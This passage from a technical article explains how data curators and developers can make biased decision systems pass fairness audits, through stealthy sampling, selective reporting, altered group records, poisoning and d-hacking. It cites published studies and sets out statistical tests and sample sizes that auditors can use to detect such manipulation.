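*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, by Kazuto Fukuchi, Satoshi Hara and Takanori Maehara, combines the two approaches. The curator discloses only genuine records, as in reweighting, but selects them so that the sample stays close to the true data in Wasserstein distance.

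The study compares this with a simpler method called case-control sampling. The curator sorts the records into four cells by group and decision, then draws a set number at random from each cell so that both groups have the same acceptance rate. This is the KL solution described above, with a target ratio of 1. In the stealthy method, the curator takes the same number from each cell but doesn't choose the records at random. To lower A's acceptance rate, for example, the curator can leave out accepted applicants from A whose incomes were just above the cutoff and add rejected applicants from A whose incomes were just below it. This hardly changes the distribution of incomes.

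Fukuchi and colleagues prove a limit on how well one common test can detect this. They imagine a game in which someone flips a fair coin and gives the auditor either an honest sample or a stealthy one, each with K records. The auditor has to guess which it is, and the auditor's "advantage" is the difference between the probability of guessing correctly and one half. The auditor knows the true distribution and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one numerical variable in the sample with the same variable in the population. For each value, it compares the share of people at or below that value, and it reports the largest difference. The theorem states that the advantage is at most

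(K / C)^(1/r) × W + a term that vanishes as K grows

W is the Wasserstein distance between stealthy and honest samples. The constants r and C describe how evenly the variable is spread out. No interval extending ε on either side of a point may contain more than (ε / C)^r of the population. The stealthy method makes W small, which lowers the limit on what the test can achieve.

For a given W, the guarantee weakens as the sample grows, because the bound rises and eventually permits detection. The condition on intervals also excludes any variable in which a noticeable share of people have exactly the same value, such as age in whole years, a yes-or-no answer or a job category. Such variables are common in audit files. The paper argues that if an auditor who knows the true distribution cannot detect the selection, no realistic auditor can. But the theorem covers only one test applied to one variable,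 so an auditor who knows less but uses a better test might still detect it.

They also ran three sets of experiments, repeating each 100 times:

| | Synthetic loans | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records the curator could choose from | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Records disclosed | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Auditor's reference records | 200 | 1,278 | 18,842 |
| Auditor's check | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on income | Wasserstein distance on features | Wasserstein distance on features |

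In the synthetic example, incomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender accepted people in one group if their income exceeded 0.5 and people in the other if it exceeded 0.3, so the acceptance rates were 50% and 70%. The auditor tested incomes in the whole sample and within each group, at the 5% significance level. Both selection methods reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 0.2 to less than 0.1. When the curator aimed for 60% in both groups, the tests rejected the stealthy samples about 5% of the time, which is how often they would reject samples drawn honestly. The tests within groups rejected the case-control samples more often. Results with two, five and ten features were similar.

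The small samples seem to explain much of this. In the group with the lower cutoff, the lender rejects everyone with an income of 0.3 or less, which is 30% of the group. If 40% of the group's disclosed members are rejected, then 40% of them must have incomes of 0.3 or less. The disclosed income distribution must therefore differ from the group's by at least 0.10, whichever records the curator chooses. With about 100 members of the group in each file, a difference has to be about 0.19 to be statistically significant. With about 370 in each file, 0.10 would be enough.

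The 60% target was also the true overall acceptance rate. It was the only target in this example that the curator could use safely, because any other would have required a larger change to the incomes.

The curator has much more freedom if decisions are partly random. In a second version of the example, a higher income raised the probability of acceptance but did not guarantee it. The curator could then choose between accepted and rejected people with the same income, which changed the acceptance rates but not the incomes. The tests rarely detected the selection for any target between 25% and 95%. Human decision-makers can be inconsistent in this way. A model can also look random to an auditor if it uses features that the auditor's reference data lack.

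The evidence from the experiments on real data is weaker. Fukuchi and colleagues found that the available tests for many features at once had too little power, so they compared Wasserstein distances instead. On COMPAS, the protected attribute was race and the decision was whether the tool rated a defendant as low risk or as medium or high risk. When the curator aimed for a rate of 60% in both groups, the stealthy samples were no further from the reference data than random samples were, while the case-control samples were further away. On Adult, where the protected attribute was sex, they trained two kinds of classifier on 10,000 separate records and then hid the classifiers' bias. They report the same pattern for both kinds.

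On Adult, stealthy sampling may have only a slight advantage over case-control sampling. When Lafargue and colleagues reran the published code, the gap in acceptance rates was 0.18 in a random sample, 0.07 in the stealthy sample and 0.02 in the case-control sample. Their distances from the reference features were 22.2, 24.1 and 23.2 respectively, so the case-control sample was closer than the stealthy one. In the original run the stealthy sample was closer, at 23.6 compared with 23.9, but differences this small are hard to separate from noise.

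The most important limitation is that the auditor's reference data contained features and group membership but no decisions. Fukuchi and colleagues say so for the synthetic example, and the distances they report for COMPAS and Adult also leave decisions out. This assumption is realistic for an auditor who compares a lender's sample with census data, because the census does not record whom the lender accepted. But it does not fit a regulator who can obtain the organisation's full records and compute the acceptance rates. On Adult, the gap between the groups' acceptance rates would be 0.07 in the 2,000 disclosed records and 0.18 in the 18,842 reference records, a difference of several standard errors.

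Lafargue and colleagues confirmed that access to decisions makes a large difference. They drew 10,000 samples from Adult with the stealthy method and applied seven tests, most of which use the decisions. Only five samples passed all seven, and the highest ratio among them was 0.47, up from 0.30 in the original data. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method, which can only aim for equal acceptance rates, when a smaller improvement would be harder to detect. Still, the study's pessimistic conclusion about detection applies mainly to auditors who cannot obtain independent records of decisions.

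### Choosing which results to report

A curator can also leave every record in place and choose which results to publish. In the 1,000-applicant file, the system makes the right decision for 80% of people in A and 75% of people in B. That gap is about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The curator could truthfully report that accuracy does not differ significantly between the groups and leave out that the system rejects 40% of the qualified people in B and 10% of those in A.

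*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) distinguishes two forms of the practice it is named after. "Inter-metric" hacking means trying several fairness measures and reporting a favourable one, while "intra-metric" hacking means keeping to one measure but adding or removing protected attributes. Meding and Hagendorff modelled the term "fairness hacking" on p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only those that reach statistical significance.

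They demonstrated both on a US survey of medical spending, using a model that predicted how much health care people would use. Of 12 measures applied to race, eight indicated bias against Black people and four against white people, so anyone could cite a measure to support either claim.

Testing many attributes creates a different problem. In a simulation with 100 people and 1,000 randomly assigned attributes, some attributes showed sizeable gaps although the authors had built in no bias. At the 5% level, chance alone should make roughly 50 of the 1,000 look significant. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of attributes tested. In the medical survey, which had 134 such attributes, the correction changed the results for race considerably:

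| Measure | Gap by race | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Demographic parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

After the correction, two of the three intervals include zero. The correction protects a developer against false accusations, but a dishonest curator can exploit it, because a curator, unlike most p-hackers, usually wants an insignificant result. Testing 132 irrelevant attributes alongside race and sex, then correcting for all of them, can make a real gap statistically insignificant. If the audit had covered only two attributes, the corrected interval for the error rate would have been about −10.6% to −2.2%, which excludes zero. A small sample has a similar effect.

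The choice of groups matters as much as the choice of measure. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained models on US census survey data to predict who had public health insurance, then evaluated the same predictions from each model in 28 ways. The evaluations treated racial minorities separately or as one group, included or excluded certain groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens. The score was the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.638 under the main evaluation and 0 under another.

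Very small groups probably account for part of this spread. When racial groups were compared separately, the score was the largest gap between any two groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data. In a group with only a few members, one or two decisions can move the true positive rate from 0 to 1. Merging such a group with others removes the noise but can also hide a consistent disadvantage, as Simson and colleagues observed.

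Separate reports on race and sex, even complete ones, can miss a disparity between combinations of the two. Suppose a firm accepts 60% of men and 40% of women in racial group A, and 40% of men and 60% of women in group B, with equal numbers of applicants in all four combinations. Men, women, A and B all have an acceptance rate of 50%, so both reports show a ratio of 1 between acceptance rates. The ratio between the worst- and best-treated combinations is 0.67.

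### Honest choices and a plan fixed in advance

Every audit involves choices like these, and many are defensible. In the best-known dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to receive a medium or high score. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both statements can be true, and an imperfect tool generally cannot satisfy both standards when the groups' reoffending rates differ. Meding and Hagendorff use the case to illustrate the problem but do not accuse either side of hacking.

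New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much discretion audit rules can leave. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. The audit may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and an employer may rely on data pooled from several employers. The law also requires auditors to divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 of these audits and found a ratio above 1 in 54% of them, generally because auditors had interpreted differently which groups could serve as the comparison.

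Whether a sample passes can depend on the comparison group. In the EEOC's example of four hiring rates, the group with the lowest rate, 45%, fails the four-fifths rule when compared with the group with the highest, 60%. It would pass, with a ratio of 0.88, if compared with the group at 51%.

Missing data on race or sex gives even more scope for choosing records so that an audit passes. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to the group in question, which they consider unlikely. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the recorded ones, the figure was 28%. Dropping these applicants may be ordinary practice, but an employer that calculated the ratios with and without them and published the better result would be misleading its readers, even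 if an auditor following ordinary practice would have published the same figures.

The difference is when the analyst made the choice and what they did with the other results. Leaving out a group of eight people because one decision would swing its ratio is reasonable if the analyst would have done so whatever the ratio was, but no test of the published numbers can establish that. An auditor who has the individual records has less to worry about because they can compute the missing results. Selective reporting is most dangerous when outsiders see only a summary, as job applicants do under the New York law.

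One remedy is to write down the planned analysis before anyone sees the results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing and justifying the attributes and measures in advance, reporting uncertainty intervals, and registering the study with a neutral party. To close the gaps described here, an audit plan would also have to specify the comparison group, the minimum group size, the treatment of people with missing information, the period covered, the sample size and any combinations of attributes. It would also have to specify technical settings such as the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for finding subgroups that a model treats differently, warns that a user could obscure violations by choosing a particular loss function.

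The plan should also require rates for each group, not just a single summary figure. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit should disclose, partly because a summary figure can show improved fairness when the improvement came from making the model worse for everyone.

Simson and colleagues prefer to publish the results of every plausible evaluation, so that readers can see how much the score depends on the analyst's choices. Meding and Hagendorff are wary of reporting every fairness measure, because the measures rest on different moral assumptions and can contradict one another. The two proposals are compatible if auditors choose one or two measures on principle in the plan and then report how the scores vary with more arbitrary choices, such as the cutoff for small groups.

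A scientist can register an analysis plan before collecting any data, but a curator usually has the records already and can try every measure privately before proposing a plan. A plan therefore offers little protection unless the auditor or a regulator writes it, or the parties agree on it before the period under audit begins. Even then, it constrains only the analysis. If the curator chooses which 826 of the 1,000 records to hand over, an auditor can follow a good plan exactly and still calculate a ratio of 0.806.

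## Training on altered data

So far, the curator has altered records of decisions the system had already made. The same alterations can get into the data a developer uses to train a model. Their effect then depends on how the developer uses the altered records.

If developers don't use the group records in training, false groups have no effect on the model, but they can distort fairness measurements made on the same file. After the 37 group swaps in the 1,000-applicant table, for example, the file passes both the four-fifths rule and equality of opportunity. Developers usually hold back part of a file for testing, but that doesn't help because a random part of an altered file contains about the same proportion of altered records.

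If the developer trains the model under a fairness constraint, false group records can prevent the constraint from correcting anything. If the curator has altered labels or features, or if the model takes the group as an input, the altered records can change the model's decisions directly. In both cases, applicants receive different decisions than they would have if the records had been accurate.

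### A fairness constraint that uses altered groups

A developer who trains under a fairness constraint looks for the most accurate model that satisfies a fairness measure on the training file. Suppose the system in the table is the most accurate model available, and the developer requires the groups' true positive rates to differ by at most 0.01.

With accurate records, the gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so the developer has to choose a different model that accepts more of the qualified people in B, fewer of those in A, or both. After the 37 swaps, the gap in the file is 0.752 − 0.748 = 0.004. The most accurate model already satisfies the constraint, so training returns it unchanged. The developer can truthfully say they trained the model for equality of opportunity, but the gap between the real groups is still 0.30.

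An equalized-odds constraint would still have forced a change, unless the curator had also made the 25 swaps among unqualified people.

Jo, Sohn and Lee (2022), in *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks*, calculated the smallest alteration that defeats an equality-of-opportunity constraint. Their attacker can change labels and groups but not features, and wants training to return the model that it would have produced without the constraint. The attacker must change at least this share of the records:

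|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

Here p is the share of all records in the file that belong to qualified people in B whom the model rejects, and q is the share that belong to qualified people in B whom it accepts. The corresponding shares for A are r and s. In the table, p = 0.100, q = 0.150, r = 0.025 and s = 0.225, so the answer is 0.01875 / 0.375 = 0.05, or 50 records.

The attacker can achieve this by re-recording 50 of B's 100 rejected qualified people as members of A. The true positive rates are then 225/300 and 150/200, both 0.75. Jo and colleagues prove that no mixture of label and group changes can do it by altering fewer records. This method needs fewer changes than the 74 in the swaps, but it is easier to notice because A grows to 550 people and B shrinks to 450. The disparate-impact ratio also rises only to 0.71.

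Smaller groups take fewer changes to attack, as they did in the audit file. If B had 100 members, with the same rates as before, about 15 changes in a file of 600 would be enough (2.5% instead of 5%). The result assumes that the developer knows the whole distribution, demands exact equality, and has a single most accurate model to return to. With a finite sample and a looser constraint, the figures would shift somewhat.

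Jo and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models trained on corrupted data could be less fair with a fairness constraint than without one. In the table's example, this could happen with 75 swaps instead of 37. The true positive rates in the file would then be 0.60 in A and 0.90 in B, the reverse of the actual rates. A developer who corrected this gap by setting a separate threshold for each group would make it harder for people in B to get in.

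### How much damage is possible in theory

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, prove that no learning method can cope with false records in every case. In their model, an adversary gains control of each training record with probability α and can replace the records it controls with anything. The adversary knows the true distribution, the other records and the learning method. The developer has only the corrupted file, but may use any method, including cleaning the data first or adjusting the model afterwards.

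For any method, there is a population in which the resulting model is needlessly unfair with probability at least one half. Its gap in acceptance rates exceeds that of another available model by at least

α / [2 P₀ P₁ (1 − α)]

or by 1 if the formula gives more than 1. P₀ and P₁ are the two groups' shares of the population. The formula gives these minimum excess gaps:

| Share of records the adversary controls | Smaller group is 50% | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 2% |
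|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Collecting more data does not help, because the proof uses two populations that look identical once the adversary has corrupted them.

In these cases the model also loses some accuracy, which might alert the developer. But Konstantinov and Lampert also prove that an adversary can leave the model as accurate as any available and still produce an excess gap in acceptance rates of at least α / (2P₀), again up to a maximum of 1. If the adversary controls 5% of the records and the smaller group is a tenth of the population, the excess gap is at least 0.25. A developer who checks only accuracy would have no reason to look further, and the bias could persist for a long time if the organisation does not record applicants' groups.

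These are worst cases. The theorems show that such populations exist, but not that a typical lender's applicants form one. The result also cannot hold for every set of models, since a model that accepts everyone is perfectly fair whatever the adversary does. For equality of opportunity, the bound without loss of accuracy falls to zero when the groups contain equal numbers of qualified people, as they do in the table. Konstantinov and Lampert believe that this is only an artefact of their proof.

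Blum and colleagues found that the developer can do better by letting the model make some decisions at random. With a small probability, their model ignores the applicant's features and accepts or rejects by a weighted coin toss, and the probabilities can differ between groups. The benefit depends on the fairness measure:

- Under demographic parity, the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α. This is the best that anyone can guarantee against this adversary even without a fairness constraint.
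- Under equality of opportunity, it is at most proportional to √α, and no method can guarantee less. If α is 1%, √α is 10%.
- Under equalized odds, the adversary can force a large loss however small α is, provided that one group is small enough.

Demographic parity is the easiest to protect because it doesn't depend on labels. If the adversary shifts a group's apparent acceptance rate slightly, the developer can compensate by accepting or rejecting a few people at random. Equality of opportunity is harder to protect. Suppose the model accepts 95% of the qualified people in a small group, and the adversary changes a few records so that the figure appears to be 100%. To lower that figure, the developer would have to find the few false records, so it may be easier to raise the other group's rate to 100% and accept the extra mistakes. Under equalized odds, the adversary can distort both error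 rates in a small group, and the model must then have the same bad rates for everyone else.

This work is less reassuring for an auditor than for a developer. Blum and colleagues' guarantee covers accuracy on the true population, but their model has to satisfy the fairness constraint only on the corrupted file. They also bound how far each group's acceptance rate can move. Under that bound, if the adversary controls 5% of the records and the groups are equal in size, a model with equal acceptance rates in the file could have a gap of up to 0.19 in the true population. If one group is a tenth of the population, the gap could be up to 0.40.

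Celis and colleagues study an adversary much more like the curator who makes the swaps. This adversary looks at the whole file, picks any fraction η of the records, and changes only the protected attribute. Their defence requires the model to satisfy a slightly relaxed fairness threshold on the altered file and to accept at least a minimum number of people from each recorded group. The second constraint rules out models whose fairness ratio is based on very few acceptances, because such a ratio is easy to distort.

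With enough data, the resulting model's error rate is within about 2η of that of the best fair model. If the target disparate-impact ratio is τ, the true ratio falls short of it by at most about

8ητ / (λ − 2η)

where λ is a known lower limit on the share of the population that the best fair model accepts from each group. Suppose that τ is 0.8 and that the best fair model accepts at least 200 of the 1,000 applicants from each group, so λ is 0.2. If the curator changed 0.1% of the records, the formula guarantees a true ratio of at least 0.77. At 1%, it guarantees only 0.44. At 7.4%, the level of the 37 swaps, the possible shortfall is larger than the target itself, so the guarantee is empty.

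The constants in such proofs are usually pessimistic. In experiments on COMPAS and Adult, the method improved fairness with a small loss of accuracy. Celis and colleagues also prove that some limit like λ is necessary. Without such a limit, no learner with a target of 0.8 can guarantee both a true ratio above 0.5 and an error rate within 50 percentage points of the best fair model's, however few records the adversary changes.

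All these defences assume a developer who wants a fair model and has received bad data. The method of Celis and colleagues also requires the developer to know η or an upper limit on it. If the developer altered the records, the existence of a robust training method does not help an auditor.

### Experiments that make models less fair

In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tested how far false training records can change a model's decisions. Their aim was to make models less fair, not to hide existing unfairness. They added these records to three datasets: COMPAS, one on German credit applicants and one on drug use. The training sets contained between 800 and 5,771 records, and the protected attribute was gender. They trained four common types of model on each dataset, giving 12 combinations, with gender as an input and no fairness constraint.

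They measured the gap between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, and reported the larger of the two. When they added as many false records as there were genuine ones, this gap reached its maximum of 1 in four of the 12 combinations. A gap of 1 means that, among either the qualified or the unqualified, the model accepted everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Two earlier attack methods never reached the maximum.

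The attack also lowered accuracy by between 4 and 42 percentage points, and by at least 18 points in 11 of the 12 combinations. The earlier methods lowered it by at most about 15 points. At this strength, a developer who wasn't monitoring fairness would probably still notice the loss of accuracy, although Chan and Tong present their attack as one that could go unnoticed in that situation. A doubling of the training set is also hard to overlook. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that ordinary models have no built-in resistance to biased training records than that an attacker could exploit this without being noticed.

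Anyone with accurate test records can measure the unfairness of a poisoned model. The swaps, by contrast, make the model no worse than before but falsify the records needed to measure its unfairness.

### Legitimate repair of training data

Developers also alter training data in order to make models fairer, and they often use the same operations as a dishonest curator. One of the oldest methods, reweighing, comes from Toon Calders and others. The developer gives every record with group s and label y the weight

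P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

Each person's weight is how common their combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it is. Suppose that 150 of the 500 people in group B were qualified, compared with 250 of the 500 in group A. The weights would be 1.33 for qualified and 0.86 for unqualified people in B, and 0.80 for qualified and 1.20 for unqualified people in A. Each group would then have a weighted total of 200 qualified and 300 unqualified people, and a model trained on the weighted file would be less likely to associate B with being unqualified.

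Replacing the label Y in the formula with the decision Ŷ gives exactly the weights a curator would use to produce an audit sample with a ratio of 1 without changing the group sizes or the overall acceptance rate.

Feldman and colleagues instead repair the features and leave the groups and labels unchanged. They adjust each feature so that people at the same rank within their own group receive the same value. For example, someone who earns more than 60% of group A and someone who earns more than 60% of group B would have the same repaired income. They then test how well a classifier can predict each person's group from the repaired features. If its error rate, averaged over the two groups, is close to one half, the features reveal almost nothing about the group. They write that the repair process "will assume good faith".

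*Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon et al., 2017) addresses nearly the same optimisation problem as a dishonest curator who wants a sample that passes the audit with little trace of alteration. Its method changes features and labels at random, with probabilities chosen to keep the new distribution as close as possible to the original. It also limits how strongly outcomes may depend on the group and how much any person's record may change.

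An auditor therefore can't tell repair from deception by looking at the operation. The two differ in disclosure and in which data the developer uses to measure fairness. An honest developer documents the changes and gives the auditor both the documentation and the original file. In the reweighing example, a classifier that made no mistakes would have a disparate-impact ratio of 1 on the weighted file, because each group has the same weighted number of qualified people, but only 0.6 among the actual applicants. The weights are harmless in training, but a developer who reports the ratio of 1 as the model's result is misleading people, even if unintentionally.

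If a model was trained on repaired features, the auditor also needs to know whether the organisation repairs the features of new applicants. If it does, the auditor should test the model on repaired features, because the model uses those to make decisions. To repair them, the organisation has to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, and the law may not let it use that information. If the organisation runs the model on unrepaired features, an audit based on repaired ones does not test the system as it is used.

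### Overfitting to a fairness measure

A developer can get a false pass without altering any records. Training usually involves some randomness, so a developer who trains the same kind of model many times gets models with similar accuracy but different fairness scores. Some of these differences are real and some are due to chance in the test data, and the best score reflects both. *D-Hacking*, by Black, Gillis and Hall, uses the term discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, for choosing a model in this way when its apparent fairness does not carry over to the people it will make decisions about. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident. Unlike the selective reporting described earlier, d-hacking changes which model the organisation uses, not just which results it publishes.

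Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each of which would accept 55% of group A and 40% of group B in the whole population, a ratio of 0.73. The developer tests each model on a new random sample of 500 people from each group. Each model has about an 8% chance of getting a ratio of 0.8 or more by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is about 80%.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect on mortgage applications from Boston. They trained four types of model with a method meant to reduce the gap in acceptance rates between men and women, and repeated this for ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. The table compares the average gap with the gap in the division where logistic regression, a simple statistical model, looked best:

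| | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap in the division most favourable to logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Support vector machine | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| Random forest | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Decision tree | 10.6% | 12.8% |

Logistic regression was the least fair of the four on average, by a factor of about two, but it was the fairest in one of the ten divisions. A developer who happened to use that division, or who tried all ten and reported only that one, could present it as the fairest overall. On German credit data, its gap was 9.2% on average and 0.8% in the best division.

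Testing on the wrong population can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained and tested the models on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7% to 30.6%. Random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0%, so a developer relying on those results would reasonably have chosen it. In the second area, however, its gap was 5.9%, compared with 2.7% for the support vector machine.

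Searching through many models is not suspicious in itself. Because a firm can lose a disparate-impact case over a less discriminatory alternative, some scholars and regulators have urged firms to carry out exactly this kind of search. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for when a firm can stop. After the firm has trained t models, the probability that the next one will beat the best so far is at most

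1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

for t of 2 or more. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds at every point in the search, so the firm can check it after each model without invalidating it. Multiplying the bound by the best model's gap gives a limit on the expected improvement, since no model can reduce the gap below zero. If δ is 5%, the firm has trained 100 models and the smallest gap is 0.05, the next model can be expected to reduce it by at most 0.004. The firm can stop once this limit is too small to justify the cost of training another model. In tests on credit, employment and housing data, the actual gain from each new model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models.

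A firm can use the rule to show a court that it searched for long enough, but not that the chosen model is as fair as its score suggests. For this reason, Hays and colleagues distinguish the measured gap from the true gap. The model with the smallest measured gap probably scored well partly by chance, so its true gap is likely to be larger. With finite test data, their guarantee also assumes that this difference does not shrink as the search continues. An auditor should therefore ask for a new test of the chosen model on records that were not used to choose it.

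The simplest safeguard Black and colleagues recommend is to measure fairness as carefully as accuracy, by averaging over many splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals. This would have immediately revealed the problem with logistic regression on the Boston data. They also suggest that developers record every analysis they run before choosing a model and a dataset, and register their testing procedure in advance. They recommend that companies selling a model for use in many settings give buyers a simple way to test it on their own data.

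These steps work only if the records are accurate. If every division comes from the file with the 37 swaps, the average gap in true positive rates will be close to zero, and averaging will make the false result look more reliable. The remaining proposal is more useful against a dishonest curator, because the regulator supplies the test records and the curator cannot alter them. The regulator would run the model on a test population the developer has never seen, much as bank regulators test banks against scenarios they do not reveal in advance. Developers can overfit even to hidden data if they receive enough scores from it, so Black and colleagues suggest that the regulator update the test set regularly or use several.

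## Testing supplied data against a reference

An auditor who holds some trusted records can use a representativeness test to check whether the supplied file could be a random draw from the same population. The auditor obtains reference data, chooses the variables to compare, fixes the test and its error rate, and sets the sample size before looking at the supplied records. The order matters because someone who has already seen the file can choose a test that finds a difference or one that doesn't, just as a developer can try many fairness measures and choose one that gives the desired result.

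### The reference data

The reference data need to include decisions. If they don't, as in a census, an auditor can detect a change in acceptance rates only through its side effects on the features. The reference data should also cover the same period and kind of applicant as the supplied file.

The reference data should also come from outside the curator's control. A regulator with the legal power can copy the organisation's full decision log or draw its own random sample from it. If the curator altered the log beforehand, the supplied data will match the reference and the test will not detect the change. Public data are a poor substitute. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* shows that a platform can easily fool a regulator whose prior knowledge comes from a public dataset, presumably because the platform can consult the same data.

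An auditor who has trusted records of groups and decisions should compute the ratio from them before testing the supplied file. Suppose the 1,000-applicant table gives the true shares in a much larger body of decisions. A random sample of 500 would then give a ratio of about 0.58, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.48 to 0.71, which already rules out 0.8. The test is still useful because reference data rarely contain everything the auditor needs. The auditor may have to rely on the supplied file for outcome labels or detailed features, and a file that misrepresents groups and decisions may be unreliable on those too. If the file fails the test, that is also evidence about the curator's conduct.

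### The variables to compare

The 37 group swaps leave every single-variable total unchanged, so an auditor who compares one variable at a time will detect nothing, however many records they have. The change appears only when the auditor compares group and decision together:

| | Share in the reference | Share after 37 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 0.300 | 0.263 |
| A, rejected | 0.200 | 0.237 |
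| B, accepted | 0.175 | 0.212 |
| B, rejected | 0.325 | 0.288 |

These four shares don't reveal every manipulation. Re-recording 83 rejected people in B as unqualified leaves all four unchanged, so an auditor who relies on true positive rates also needs trusted outcome labels.

### What each test compares

The simplest test for a table like this is the chi-square test. With n supplied records, the statistic is

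X² = n × Σ (supplied share − reference share)² / reference share

where the sum runs over the four combinations. Only 5% of honest samples give a value above 7.81. The test works for any set of categories but cannot use continuous features such as income unless the auditor groups them into bands.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles continuous variables, but only one at a time. For a yes-or-no decision, it only compares two overall acceptance rates, which are both 47.5% here. An auditor could run it separately within each group, where the rates differ, but the standard version detects differences too rarely when many people share the same value.

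A test based on KL divergence compares the probability of each combination in the two files. On the four combinations it is almost the same as the chi-square test, because twice the sample size times the divergence behaves much like X². With detailed features, an edited record usually makes the divergence from the complete file infinite. If the reference is only another sample, unaltered records will also contain combinations missing from it, so the divergence is infinite whether or not the file was altered. The auditor then has to group the features into broad bands. KL divergence also ignores how similar two values are, so a one-dollar edit to someone's income counts as much as a large one.

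Wasserstein distance does take similarity into account. If a change of group or of decision each counts as a distance of 1, the swaps move the four shares by a distance of 0.074. But the result depends on the units. If the auditor measures income in dollars, changing someone's group counts the same as changing their income by a dollar, and the swaps become almost undetectable. Putting all the features on a common scale helps, but ordinary variation across many features can still hide a change in one or two columns.

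Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses a kernel, which is a function k that scores how similar two records are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives the formula

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] − 2E[k(p, q)] + E[k(q, q′)]

Here p and p′ are independent records from one distribution, q and q′ are independent records from the other, and E is the average. If the distributions are the same, records are as similar across the two files as within them, and the result is zero. According to *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026), MMD is a true distance with kernels that statisticians call characteristic, so it is zero only when the distributions are the same.

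In principle, MMD can detect any difference between the supplied data and the reference, but in a finite sample it can miss many. For the swaps, the MMD on group and decision alone is 0.074 × (1 − κ), where κ is the similarity of two records that differ only in group or only in decision. With the common Gaussian kernel, scaled by the median distance between records, κ is about 0.61. If the auditor adds 20 standardised features, two people who differ only in group look nearly identical, so κ rises to about 0.99 and the MMD falls almost to zero. It is therefore better to run one test on groups and decisions and another on the full records.

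Wasserstein and MMD tests need a threshold above which a distance counts as suspicious. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that this threshold typically depends on the sample sizes. An auditor with a complete reference file can find it by drawing thousands of random samples from the file, each the same size as the supplied data, and taking the distance that only 5% of them exceed. An auditor with only a reference sample can instead pool it with the supplied data, split the pooled records at random many times and measure how far apart the two parts usually are.

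### How many records the auditor needs

A power calculation gives the chance that a test will detect a particular change. For the swaps, each share moves by 0.037, so the sum in the chi-square formula is

0.037² × (1/0.300 + 1/0.200 + 1/0.175 + 1/0.325) = 0.0234

Standard tables show that, for a test on four shares at the 5% level, n times this sum must reach 10.90 for an 80% chance of detection. The auditor therefore needs about 465 records (10.90 / 0.0234).

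| Supplied records | Chance of detecting the change from 0.583 to 0.806 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | 42% |
| 465 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

These figures are for an auditor who knows the true shares. Estimating them from 10,000 reference records raises the number of supplied records needed only to about 490, but if the reference is the same size as the supplied file, each needs about 960 records. If the supplied file is a sizeable fraction f of the complete file, honest samples vary less than the formula predicts, and the auditor should divide X² by (1 − f).

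An auditor who cares only about the ratio can test the gap in acceptance rates alone. That requires about 335 records instead of 465, but it can miss other changes, such as a shift in group sizes.

Adding outcome labels can decrease or increase the number of records a test needs. The 37 swaps involve only qualified people, and they more than double the small number of qualified people in A whom the system rejected. With trusted labels, a test on all eight combinations of group, label and decision needs only about 170 records to detect the swaps. The reweighted sample described earlier has the same four shares as the swaps, but it spreads the change over both qualified and unqualified people. For that sample, the eight-way test needs about 610 records, because the labels add categories to check but no extra signal. An auditor rarely knows which manipulation to expect, so it makes sense to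 plan both tests and set the sample size for the more demanding case.

Running several tests produces more false alarms. If an auditor ran seven independent tests at the 5% level and rejected any file that failed one of them, about 30% of unaltered files would fail. Tests on the same records overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.71%. The four-way test then needs about 700 records for an 80% chance of detection.

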